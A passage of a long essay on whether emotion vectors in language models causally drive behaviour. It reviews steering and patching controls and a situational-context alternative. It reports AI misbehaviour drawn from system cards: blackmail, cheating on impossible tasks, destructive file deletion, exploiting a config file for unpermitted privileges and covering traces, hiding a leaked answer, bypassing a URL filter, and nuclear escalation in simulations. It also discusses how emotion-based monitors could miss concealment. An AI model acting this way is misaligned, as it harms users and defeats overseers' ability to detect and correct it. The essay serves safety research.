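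Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake, because replacing (−1,0) with (1,0) leaves the output at 0.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Makelov's team had tested for illusions by removing the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checking whether the patch still worked. Wu's team applies this test to a tiny network that copies its input x through three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the third carries the signal, and both sides regard its direction as genuine. When the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching that direction gives an output of 5. After the part that the next layer ignores is removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

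Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. In one experiment on GPT-2, patching a single direction in the middle of a layer gave the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They think a well-supported case would be an interesting discovery about the network's latent structure. That view is reasonable if the goal is to learn everything a network can do, but a pathway that was inactive when a model resorted to blackmail can't explain why it did so.

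### Where the dispute stands

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions depended on them. They then trained directions to change the pronoun a model chose. When the pathways were of the more easily detected kinds, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through them, so optimization had favored the planted shortcut over the model's own mechanism.

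The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. The researchers restricted later units to the ranges they show in natural runs and checked how much of the decision survived. No successful patch of whole activations depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. Among successful patches along the difference between two averages, the method most similar to emotion steering, at most 0.2% did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious after the researchers prevented the search from using the direction it would normally find.

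We can't tell from these low rates how common the problem is. The check caught 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that pushed single units out of their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of ordinary values. The tasks also concerned grammar and pronouns, which need a single word, so the rates may not hold for long decisions such as whether to cheat.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a trained direction often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation does. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output the other way. In the example above, the diagonal part contributes +1 and the remainder contributes −1, for a total of zero. In a test on film reviews, a trained direction moved a small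 Qwen model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire final activation did. When the researchers instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. This weakens Hewitt's argument from performance, because training that rewards a large effect can create an effect that the model never produces by itself.

The emotion vectors are less prone to these problems for two reasons. Researchers add them to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely than in the middle of a layer. And in the two-number example, subtracting one average from the other would give a vector with only the first number, and adding that vector would have no effect.

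But the averages come from stories, and the experiments apply them to office emails and programming tasks. A "desperate" vector might contain a component for melodramatic narration, which varies from story to story and never appears in the emails. Adding the vector would activate it too. The whole-activation comparison would help here, because if adding "desperate" increased blackmail more than inserting the entire activation from a naturally desperate run, the model's own desperation could not account for the excess.

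### Activations outside their normal range

Even without a hidden pathway, an intervention can create an activation unlike any the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1,0) with the second coordinate of (0,1), two points on the circle's edge, gives (1,1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. They also found that three common intervention methods, including adding the difference between two averages, moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

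An unnatural activation produced by steering is harmless when its unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It can also be acceptable when the claim is only that a vector is enough to control the model. But when the claim is that the model normally uses the vector, Grant and colleagues warn that an unnatural activation may produce the expected behavior by triggering other computations.

As a rough guide to scale, all eight emotion directions together accounted for 4.66% and 8.10% of an activation's squared length in Khan and colleagues' Qwen models, or roughly 22% and 28% of its length. If Claude is similar, a single vector half as long as the activation adds far more emotion than the model usually represents. Some of Claude's steered output also reads as if the steering was very strong. Anthropic reports that when "calm" was subtracted, Claude wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

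Measuring how far the steered activation lies from natural ones is a poor safeguard. In the pronoun test, Liu and Chen found that successes through planted pathways lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. A better control is to record the "desperate" reading in many ordinary runs and then set it only to values that occurred in similar circumstances.

Testing a range of steering strengths also helps, though a sudden jump doesn't necessarily indicate damage. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models how likely Llama 3.1 8B is to answer questions in the manner of a given personality. In this model, steering adds to the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behavior divided by the probability of its absence. The model's predictions had a 0.98 correlation with Llama's probabilities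 at strengths not used for fitting.

Suppose the log odds start at −4, a probability of 1.8%. Adding 2 raises the probability to 12%, adding another 2 raises it to 50%, and a third 2 raises it to 88%. The same increase in log odds adds about 10 percentage points in the first step and 38 in the second. This may explain the abrupt change of tone that Jeong found in GPT-2. Testing only one steering strength can also make an emotion vector look far more powerful than a control vector, even when another strength would show that both have some effect.

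### Words and other shortcuts

A vector added to the residual stream contributes to the final token scores unless later layers cancel it. If the "joyful" vector points partly toward the output direction for the word "joy", adding it raises that word's score directly. This can happen even if the model has no representation of its own joy. About a third of the vectors Hong examined in Llama pointed toward their own emotion word.

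Steering results are weakest as evidence of a cause when experiments score emotional tone, because the vector may directly boost emotion words. One control is to add a vector built only from the output directions of emotion words and see whether it works as well. Another is to steer only while the model reads, as Khan and colleagues did by adding their vectors to the tokens of the tweet or review and not to the instructions or the position where the model answers. The vectors therefore could not directly boost the word "positive", and the effect had to reach the answer through attention.

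A vector may also push the model toward some irrelevant feature of the answer. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that models are easier to steer toward certain answer positions or tokens, and that for every behavior it tested, some inputs moved in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a positive average effect for seven types of prompt, but many individual cases went the other way. Researchers can detect a position effect by swapping the order and labels of the options, and they can report results for each prompt to show where steering had the opposite effect.

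### Success measured along the vector itself

Some studies check whether steering worked by reading the activation along the vector they added. Adding the vector always raises this reading at the point of addition, as in the earlier example of the "afraid" vector. Jeong reports rises of 16 to 7,591 across all nine models as evidence that steering works at every scale. But Jeong scaled each added vector to the length of the model's activations and added it at every layer, so the readings had to rise, and they would rise more in a model with longer activations.

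Jeong warns that the largest figures reflect the geometry of the activation space, not stronger emotion. The main evidence in that study comes from the outside classifier that scored the text. Wang and colleagues' ablations lack a comparable outside check. Experimenters can control for this by scoring something the vector doesn't define, such as an action or a judgment by readers who don't know which texts came from a steered model.

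### Readable but hard to steer with

Conversely, a direction can be easy for a probe to read but have little effect when added, so the probe result alone can make it seem much more important than it is. Khan and colleagues trained probes that classified tweets well, but in the larger model, steering along the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions shifted the answer by only 0.276 at the highest strength. The median shift for random directions was 0.136, and the most effective one reached 0.590.

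The vector was contaminated by a single pattern that accounted for more than 99% of the variation in activations on neutral text at the layers used. Removing this pattern raised the effect to 1.214, twice that of the best random direction, though probes became slightly less accurate. In the smaller model, it also raised the cosine similarity between the emotion-based direction and one computed from positive and negative tweets from 0.076 to 0.717. A weak steering effect therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a concept, since the experimenter may have a poor vector for it.

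### Which controls have the emotion studies used?

Random vectors are the most common control, and not only in work on emotions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) also uses them when steering models from one language to another. But random vectors are an easy control to beat, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with anything the model uses. In Khan's smaller model, seven random directions captured about 1% of the sentiment direction, while the emotion directions captured 59%.

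A stricter comparison uses vectors for non-emotional concepts, extracted in the same way from the same kind of stories. For "desperate", these could include "hurried", "outnumbered" or "short of money". If steering with "hurried" caused as much cheating as steering with "desperate", the result would not be specific to an emotion. This comparison is needed because, as Anthropic itself cautions in a passage Peiris quotes, the vectors may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings" in the stories.

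| Control | What it can expose | Emotion studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size | Any disturbance has the same effect | Khan and colleagues; Xing and colleagues; the Gemma 3 blackmail test |
| Vectors for non-emotional concepts | The effect isn't specific to emotion | Khan and colleagues, with a sentiment direction |
| A range of strengths | The effect reverses, or needs an extreme push | Anthropic; Jeong; Khan and colleagues; the Gemma 3 blackmail test |
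| Ablation | The behavior doesn't need the direction | Khan and colleagues; Xing and colleagues; Wang and colleagues, on internal readings |
| Patching in natural activations | The effect needs values the model never produces | Keeman, with whole activations |

Anthropic plotted blackmail and cheating against steering strength and compared several emotions. Those comparisons partly substitute for a random control, because "desperate" and "calm" moved both behaviors in opposite directions, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to do. In the preference experiment, the unsteered activities were another check. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention random vectors, non-emotional vectors, ablation or patching, so the published case for blackmail and cheating relies on evidence that steering is sufficient to change those behaviors.

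Khan and colleagues ran the most complete tests, but these concern how models classify other people's writing. They also compared the cleaned emotion direction with a sentiment direction. On film reviews, the sentiment direction shifted the larger model's answer by 2.326, compared with 1.208 for the emotion direction. The two were almost equally effective on tweets. The researchers conclude that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

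Xing and colleagues also varied the layer and position at which they added their vectors, looked at other outputs, and removed the whole space that the emotion vectors span. They used only images that the model had already classified correctly and remeasured its unsteered accuracy in every run, so ordinary variation between runs was less likely to be mistaken for an effect. Their main measure was still emotion recognition, not a choice between actions.

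The studies of tone did less to isolate the vector. Jeong tested five strengths and used an outside classifier, which guards against a circular measure but doesn't rule out that the vector simply made emotion words more likely. The blind human ratings in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* have the same limitation, since a reader will correctly call a text joyful if the vector has filled it with joyful words.

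Hong's replication of the preference experiment kept Anthropic's unsteered comparison group. In the Gemma 3 blackmail test, steering with random directions made the text incoherent, so the comparison shows only that the calming vector is less disruptive than random directions. It doesn't show whether steering in another direction that kept the text coherent would also have reduced blackmail.

Patching in natural values remains the largest gap. Keeman patched whole activations and tested only whether the model could name an emotion. For blackmail, a researcher could run the same scenario twice, once with a distant deadline and once with seven minutes left, and exchange only the "desperate" readings between the runs. The combined activation might still be unusual, as the circle example shows, but the size of the change would match a difference the model produces without steering. If the blackmail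 rate changed with the exchanged reading, and ablating the difference made blackmail equally likely under both deadlines, the direction would have a role in the behavior that steering alone can't demonstrate.

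## Do the vectors track emotions or situations?

Even if swapping the "desperate" readings between two runs changed the blackmail rate, the direction might represent the model's circumstances, such as having seven minutes and one move left, rather than desperation. This is the situational-context hypothesis, which the cosmologist Hiranya Peiris set out in April 2026.

According to Peiris, a model organizes its internal representations around the structure of the problem it faces, then does what usually follows in such a situation. For example, an agent running out of options takes extreme measures, one with a clear path and the right tools pushes through boundaries, and one that has already broken a rule while being observed hides the violation. Emotion vectors would capture only part of this structure.

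A simplified model with two numbers per activation shows what the vectors could miss. The first number represents how few options remain, and the second represents how likely it is that someone is watching. If stories about desperate characters differ from other stories only in the first number, the "desperate" vector is (1,0). An unwatched model with few options might have the activation (3,0) and a watched one (3,4), and both would have a "desperate" reading of 3. If the first number drives cheating, adding the vector will increase cheating, as it did in Anthropic's experiments. But if the second number leads the model to hide its cheating, the "desperate" reading won't reflect that.

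On the functional-emotion view, the vector represents desperation itself. It activates in situations where a person would be desperate and pushes the model toward what a desperate person might do. Under both views, emotional content should activate the vectors, steering should work, and similar emotions should have similar vectors. To find cases where the two views' predictions differ, Peiris looked in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing that Anthropic published on April 7, 2026.

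### Relaxed and destructive

Peiris's first piece of evidence is about destructive actions, such as deleting files the user never asked the model to delete. Anthropic collected real programming sessions in which the model had taken such actions, cut each transcript just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. The model was generally less likely to do damage when it first wrote out some reasoning.

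The researchers then steered the model with many vectors. Adding pleasant emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it reason less and take more destructive actions, while adding unpleasant ones such as "frustration" and "paranoia" made it reason more and take fewer destructive actions. They also tried persona vectors, which researchers build from text that models write when told to act with a certain personality. The vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" had the same effect as the unpleasant emotions.

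The pattern also appeared without steering. Pleasant emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than in comparison transcripts, and unpleasant and rigorous ones were less active. However, the model stopped to reason in the comparison transcripts, so the difference may reflect acting rather than pausing, whether or not the action is destructive.

So Peiris reports this finding correctly. She points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both have the same effect on behavior. She attributes this to both putting the model in a careful, risk-aware situational context.

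Anthropic explains the result by analogy with people, who can ruminate and feel less agency when they have unpleasant emotions. On this reading, unpleasant vectors push the model to stop and think, and pleasant ones push it to act. This also accounts for the similarity Peiris noticed, since two different representations can both make a model deliberate. Another comparison in the system card suggests that the two representations are different. The rigor vectors were more active in the finished model than in the version trained only to predict text, while the emotion vectors were mostly unchanged. And because "careful" describes how an agent approaches a situation, Peiris's explanation works only if context includes much more than the number of options or the presence of an observer.

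To test whether the emotion vectors work by changing how much the model deliberates, an experimenter could insert the same written reasoning into every run and then steer toward "relaxed". Any remaining increase in destructive actions would have to come from some other effect of the steering.

Peiris also sees a tension between this finding, that unpleasant emotions protect against bad behavior, and the finding that desperation precedes cheating. The two findings involve different emotions and tasks, so both can be true. A relaxed person may be less likely to panic and cheat, but also less likely to check a folder before deleting it. Together, though, the findings rule out the idea that a calmer model is always safer. In its summary of the Sonnet 4.5 study, Anthropic suggested monitoring vectors for desperation or panic as an early warning of misaligned behavior. Monitoring only those vectors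 could easily miss destructive actions, which tend to follow pleasant emotions.

### Satisfied with a wrong proof

The evidence about desperation in Mythos Preview comes only from measuring activations. Anthropic found that the activation of unpleasant emotion vectors rose "in some cases" before behavior such as cheating, a qualification that Peiris's summary leaves out. Anthropic describes no steering test of this in the model and concludes only that representations of unpleasant emotion may cause some undesirable behavior.

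In one transcript, a user asked the model to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway. The "desperate" reading rose steadily while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", then dropped when it settled for proving a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and "desperate" spiked again when the model briefly doubted that it would work. Toward the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

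Peiris says the satisfaction is anomalous on the functional-emotion view, because the model had achieved nothing. On the situational view, every change in the readings follows a change in circumstances. The model runs out of options, commits to a path, encounters a threat to that path, and finally presents finished work, which is the same situation whether or not the work is correct.

The system card supports Peiris's description of the episode, but the satisfaction is anomalous only if the model represented the proof as wrong. People are often satisfied with wrong proofs because they believe they have succeeded. Anthropic doesn't report whether the model represented this proof as valid. Even if the model represented it as wrong, the satisfaction readings might have risen only because emotion vectors follow the tone of the text the model is about to write, and that text was confident.

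In a second transcript, the model needed a command-line tool, but the tool returned no output. The model tried 847 times, using workarounds such as writing the output as filenames and sending it through internet address lookups. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology to the user. The situational view can explain all of this, because the model was running out of options and then had to report failure. But the model's own wording may also have contributed to the activations, since it wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate".

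Peiris objects that the functional-emotion view is hard to falsify because its supporters can name a different emotion for every kind of misbehavior. Her own view has the same problem, since one can always name a different situation. Both views would be easier to test if they made predictions about cases where a situation occurs without the emotion that usually accompanies it. For example, a user might set a task that has no honest solution but say that failure is fine and a partial answer is welcome. The model then has few options but little reason for despair, so a vector's activation should rise if it represents a lack of options but stay low if it represents desperation.

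### Preferred tasks

Peiris also uses the system card's findings about preferences. Anthropic had four Claude models choose between paired tasks from a set of 3,600, rated the tasks by how often each model chose them, and recorded the emotion readings just before the replies. The ratings correlated with readings related to arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 and with those related to pleasantness at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concludes that the readings reflect heightened engagement with preferred tasks and not necessarily pleasant emotion.

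This differs from the Sonnet 4.5 study, where pleasant emotions were associated with preferred activities. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since the 64 activities in that study ranged from appealing to repugnant, while most of the 3,600 tasks were everyday requests. Peiris takes the result as a sign that the vectors capture something other than what their names suggest. But an emotion could also reasonably track engagement. Surprise and awe, for example, are emotions that aren't always pleasant.

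A second result is harder to interpret as the model's own emotion. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose the task where it could be most helpful, "desperate" was the emotion most strongly correlated with its choices (0.48). The model was probably choosing to help desperate people. Anthropic cautions that the vectors represent the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, so a high "desperate" reading may reflect both someone else's situation and their feelings.

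### Did desperation change the behavior?

Peiris argues that steering a model toward calm might change how it writes without changing what it does. As evidence, she says that desperation steering "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome". Anthropic reported nearly the reverse in its Sonnet 4.5 experiments. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating as much as subtracting the "calm" vector did, and in some cases the model cheated while its writing stayed composed.

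Peiris describes the increase correctly one section earlier. She may have meant that both interventions increased cheating but produced different styles of writing. That would be accurate, but it wouldn't support her practical argument, because steering toward "calm" reduced both cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5. The experiments on destructive actions in Mythos Preview give better support for distrusting calm as a remedy, since "peaceful" and "relaxed" made that behavior worse.

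She also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, amplifying it should have made the model visibly desperate. But people can cheat out of desperation and still write calmly, because the cause of a decision need not affect the tone in which someone explains it. The cases where the model cheated calmly also fit the situational view. If part of the "desperate" vector represents that no honest option remains, adding it could make the model treat the task as impossible, and the model might then cheat without any agitation.

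### Two sets of tools on the same episodes

The tests Peiris proposes rely on features like those in the rhyming experiments. A network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds these features without emotion labels, and researchers name each one afterward, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the system card, Anthropic reported both emotion vectors and SAE features for destructive actions, but only emotion vectors for the failed tasks. It analyzed two episodes of concealment with SAE features and an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words.

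In the first episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to plant code in a configuration file that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to disable itself afterward. The verbalizer's descriptions sounded excited while the model built the exploit ("OH WAIT - even better!") and strategic while it removed the traces ("cleanup to avoid detection"). In the second episode, an accidentally overbroad database search revealed the answer to the model's task. The model submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

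Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during these episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, she argues, then emotion vectors cannot measure the structure that matters for safety. She expects the first episode to be especially informative. She thinks the functional-emotion view predicts that the emotion readings will persist from the exploit into the cover-up, while the situational view predicts that they will go flat once the cover-up begins.

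If the readings were flat, a monitor built on emotion vectors would have missed both episodes. Flat readings wouldn't show that desperation plays no part in cheating on impossible tasks, because emotions can cause one kind of misconduct without causing every kind. People, too, sometimes deceive coldly. The functional-emotion view also doesn't predict that the readings will persist. Anthropic found that emotion vectors follow the current text and not a lasting mood, so excitement could drive the exploit and be gone by the time the model covers it up.

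The comparison is also uneven. Researchers chose the 171 emotions in advance, while an autoencoder usually has many thousands of features, so a search for active ones is likely to find something. Some autoencoder features also relate to emotions. In another episode, Mythos Preview had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. As it considered emptying them, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated.

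Anthropic compared an "unsafe and risky code" feature with the emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with cosine similarities of only 0.13. Peiris suggests making the same comparison for the concealment features, which needs no new model runs, to see whether they lie in a different region.

Similarity to single vectors could understate the overlap, because a feature can lie partly along many of them. A cosine of 0.13 means that one emotion vector accounts for 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the feature's squared length. Ten emotion vectors at right angles to one another, each with that similarity, would account for 17%. "Hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" probably point in similar directions, so the total for such a group would be lower. A better measure is the share of the feature's squared length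 that lies in the space spanned by all the emotion vectors, compared with the share for random directions. In a space with 4,608 dimensions, like Gemma's, 170 dimensions would capture an average of 3.7% of a random direction's squared length.

The third proposal is to use both sets of tools on simulated international crises. Peiris cites a study by Kenneth Payne in which three leading models, including Claude, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. If a model escalates because stories about crises with few options usually end in escalation, emotion readings might not show it.

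### Joint readings in a later model

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 provides both emotion readings and verbal descriptions of activations for some transcripts. Anthropic ran probes, including emotion probes, on every transcript during most of the training that turned the model into an assistant. An automated system then examined the concerning cases, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, the later version of the verbalizer.

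In a case similar to the concealment of the leaked answer, a programming agent found the reference solution in the project's version history, used it, and didn't mention this in its final report. A "feeling bored" probe flagged the transcript, which Anthropic hadn't expected. At the point where the model justified its choice, the decoded text described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice rather than matching the grader. At least one emotion probe was therefore active during deception, though boredom is not an obvious cause of it.

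In another transcript, a "feeling resigned" probe flagged a long session of optimizing code that the model decided to end. The decoded text repeatedly mentioned tiredness, but the model's writing never did. One description combined a situational reason with an emotional one, "given diminishing returns and visual fatigue". A "feeling anxious" probe flagged a conversation with a furious user. The model's reasoning was sympathetic to the user, but the decoded text described the user as manipulative and abusive, which is a judgment about the situation as much as an emotion.

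Researchers noticed these transcripts because of their high probe scores, so the cases can't show how often concealment fails to raise the emotion readings. In one case from a different kind of testing, Mythos 5 split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. Anthropic reports that the decoded text described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter" but gives no emotion readings. It also warns that these decodings can contain hallucinations and don't establish that the model is acting on the concepts they mention.

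The same system card shows that a model's representation of its situation can be wrong. Mythos 5 was asked for an exhaustive search but stopped after a single tool call. The decoded text mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Researchers testing Peiris's view therefore need to measure the situation as the model represents it, which may differ from the actual one.

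None of the June cases compares which signal changed first or intervenes on either one.

### Why the order can't decide

Peiris's test for the failed tasks depends on whether SAE features associated with cheating activate before, alongside or after the rise in desperation. If they activate before or alongside it, she concludes that desperation correlates with the situation but doesn't cause the cheating.

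A situation can affect behavior through the emotion vector. The model might represent that its options have run out, which might raise the "desperate" activation and so make cheating more likely. A functional emotion would normally work this way, just as a hiker notices a bear, becomes afraid, and runs. The situational features would come first in this chain, but they would also come first if the emotion vector had no effect, so the order doesn't show whether the vector affects behavior.

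If a feature for cheating activates before "desperate" rises, desperation probably didn't give the model the idea of cheating, but it could still influence whether the model acts on the idea. The order would rule out desperation as a cause only if "desperate" consistently rose after the model had committed to cheating.

The published curves are also too coarse for close comparisons of timing. Anthropic plotted averages over 500 tokens for the failed proof transcript and 2,000 for the broken tool. If each point averages the tokens on both sides of it, a sudden rise starts to lift the 500-token curve 250 tokens before it occurs. If each point averages only the preceding tokens, the curve reaches its new level hundreds of tokens late. Shorter averages would help, but if both measurement tools read the same layer, their readings at any one token come from the same list of numbers, so neither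 reading can come before the other at that token.

### How much runs through the vector

Researchers could instead measure how much of the situation's effect passes through the emotion vector. Suppose they write two versions of each programming task, one with a time limit that an honest solution can meet and one with a limit that it can't. On the first version, the model cheats in 10% of runs and the "desperate" reading is usually 1. On the second, it cheats in 60% of runs and the reading is usually 5.

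The researchers then repeat the impossible version while holding the "desperate" reading at its normal level, meaning the level it has when the model isn't stuck. If u is the vector scaled to length 1, r is the current reading and r₀ is the normal one, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h + (r₀ − r)u

With r = 5 and r₀ = 1, the experimenters subtract 4u and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The model still has all the information about its failures that lies in other directions. Suppose it now cheats in 40% of runs.

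Being stuck raised the cheating rate by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%. Holding the vector at its normal level removed 20 of those points, so being stuck caused the other 30 in ways that don't depend on the vector. Desperation, or whatever the vector represents, would be a cause of the cheating but not the main one. As with the threatening prompts earlier, the timing could look the same whatever the vector's share of the effect.

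The researchers can also do the reverse and raise the reading to 5 in runs where the model isn't stuck. The result need not be another 20 points:

| | "Desperate" reading held at 1 | "Desperate" reading at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stuck | 10% | 15% |
| Stuck | 40% | 60% |

In this example, the vector adds 5 points when an honest solution is available and 20 when it isn't. That would make sense if desperation mattered mainly when the model had no better option. The share of the effect that runs through the vector therefore depends on which row one uses. The bottom row is the relevant one for explaining why a stuck model cheats. An experiment that only adds "desperate" to an ordinary task measures something closer to the top row.

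Real experiments would need many runs. With 100 runs per condition, a difference between 60% and 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With 15, as in the Gemma 3 blackmail test, the margin would be 35 points, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference of that size.

Like the ablations discussed earlier, the intervention could understate or overstate the vector's role. Later layers may rebuild the reading from the model's other information about its failures, which would hide part of that role. If the vector overlaps with a representation of having few options, some of the 20 points are due to the model representing its situation rather than an emotion.

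### Separating the two components

To address the overlap, researchers could build a separate "few options" vector from unemotional texts, such as descriptions of a delivery route with one road open and the same route with ten. They could then split the "desperate" vector into the part that lies along the "few options" vector and the part that doesn't, and one at a time, hold each part at its normal level. If holding the first part lowered cheating to 40% and holding the second left it at 60%, the effect would come from the representation of having few options. The opposite result would mean something else in the "desperate" vector matters, possibly the emotion.

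Researchers can build vectors for situations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made one by contrasting prompts in which someone monitors the model's outputs with matched prompts in which nobody does. It made two others, one for recognizing a test and one for behaving differently when observed. Subtracting these vectors from an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behavior in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Control vectors built from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or no clear effect.

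Peiris doesn't discuss this experiment, but it supports part of her case. Being watched is one of the situational dimensions she lists, and the model's representation of it affects what the model does. Subtracting the vector also reduces something the model already represents, so the result is better evidence about the model's ordinary behavior than the result of adding a large amount of "desperate". In June, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded similarly affects its behavior, though mostly in superficial habits of communication.

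The experiment didn't test whether this influence lies outside the emotion vectors, since a vector for being watched could contain some fear or nervousness. Researchers could remove the part that lies in the space spanned by the emotion vectors and subtract only the remainder. If misaligned behavior still increased, a representation that emotion probes can't detect would be influencing the model, as Peiris predicts. That result wouldn't show that the "desperate" vector is only a partial reading of the situation. Testing that would require splitting the "desperate" vector as well.

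## Is the model only imitating emotional writing from its training data?

Whether the "desperate" vector represents despair or a lack of options, the model learned it from text written mostly by people. The claim that the model is only imitating can mean three things. It can mean that the model learned its emotion vectors from human writing, that it uses them to portray characters, including the assistant that users talk to, or that the vectors do nothing beyond this portrayal.

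The first two claims are compatible with causal influence. If a model represents a character as frightened in order to write the character's lines, changing that representation changes the lines. Only the third claim limits what the vectors can do, and that limit is loose when the character can send emails and delete files.

### Where the vectors come from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of mostly human-written text. It then learns to behave as an assistant, such as Claude, in post-training. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired its emotion vectors in pretraining, and post-training increased activations of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" while decreasing those of intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

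Results from open models also point to pretraining as the source. Hollowell found the emotion vectors in a base version of Gemma, which had no post-training. *The Pain Axis* reports a pain direction in 11 base models and 14 post-trained ones. The direction separated painful sentences from others about equally well in both groups, and it worked about as well in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion.

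Claude's readings changed after post-training, which shows that they don't simply reproduce the reactions of an average writer. The model could still be imitating, though, because Anthropic may have trained it to portray a more subdued character. The changes are also only weak evidence that the vectors influence replies. Post-training adjusts a model according to what it writes, so a shift in the "gloomy" reading suggests the reading is somehow connected to the replies, but it could have shifted as a side effect.

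### One set of vectors for every character

Anthropic found that the same vectors represent the emotions of whichever character the text is about. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own at the end. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector activated first on the executive's emails and later on Claude's reasoning, in the role of Alex, that only seven minutes remained. We would expect this if the vectors help the model portray people, since a novelist uses the same understanding of grief for every grieving character.

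Anthropic compares the model playing the assistant to a method actor, whose idea of a character shapes the performance. Developers specify some of the assistant's traits but can't anticipate every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

The comparison to method acting supports a causal role for the vectors, but it has limits. Method actors often draw on their own emotions, and the comparison doesn't establish that a model has any. An actor also has a life outside the role, whereas Claude's vectors mostly follow the current text. Finally, a model playing an assistant may have real tools, unlike an actor playing a murderer with a rubber knife. If the model deletes a folder, the files are gone even if it was playing a role.

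### Choosing a kind of story

Imitation can explain actions as well as tone. In novels and news reports, desperate people lie, steal and threaten more often than calm people do. A model that predicts text about desperate people should therefore predict these acts more often. Adding the "desperate" vector may only change which kind of story the model continues.

Suppose the model treats the blackmail test as a mixture of two stories, one with a desperate protagonist and one with a composed one. If w is the weight on the desperate story, then

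P(blackmail) = w × P(blackmail | desperate) + (1 − w) × P(blackmail | composed)

If steering Claude toward desperation pushed w all the way to 1, and steering it toward calm pushed w all the way to 0, then the resulting blackmail rates of 72% and zero are the two conditional probabilities. With an unsteered rate of 22%, w is then 22/72, or about 0.31. The formula would fit any three rates with the unsteered one in the middle, so its fit to these rates isn't evidence for the account.

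In this account, the vector is still a cause of the blackmail, because it changes w, and w changes the probability of blackmail. But the vector does this only by selecting a story.

The cases in which Claude cheated in a composed tone rule out only a crude version of the imitation explanation, in which the vector simply makes the prose agitated. Claude could still be imitating fiction, which contains many desperate characters who speak calmly.

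Salvaggio (2026), in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, compares steering with a pain vector to a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude began answering unrelated questions as if it were the bridge, but nobody took this as evidence that it was one. The comparison is a good argument against inferring feelings from steered text. It is not an argument against the feature having a causal role, since strengthening it made Claude talk that way.

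A model can also act out a state when no vector is applied. In a hackathon project, a team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave two Qwen3 models a tool for steering themselves with 40 vectors, some of them named after drugs. In a placebo condition the tool did nothing, yet the drug names alone were often enough to make the models act intoxicated. But names don't explain everything the models did. Unpleasant vectors such as "melancholic" made up about three times as large a share of the smaller model's choices when the steering was real as under placebo.

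### A pain direction in 25 models

*The Pain Axis*, which Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg released in September 2026 and have since revised twice, adds findings that the imitation account would have to explain. The researchers wrote 200 sentences. Half describe physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half are controls. Some describe things that share a feature with pain, such as fear, anger, bad news, or painless bodily sensations, and others are neutral, such as "The train enters the station." The researchers computed the pain direction much as others had computed emotion vectors, using the controls as the baseline.

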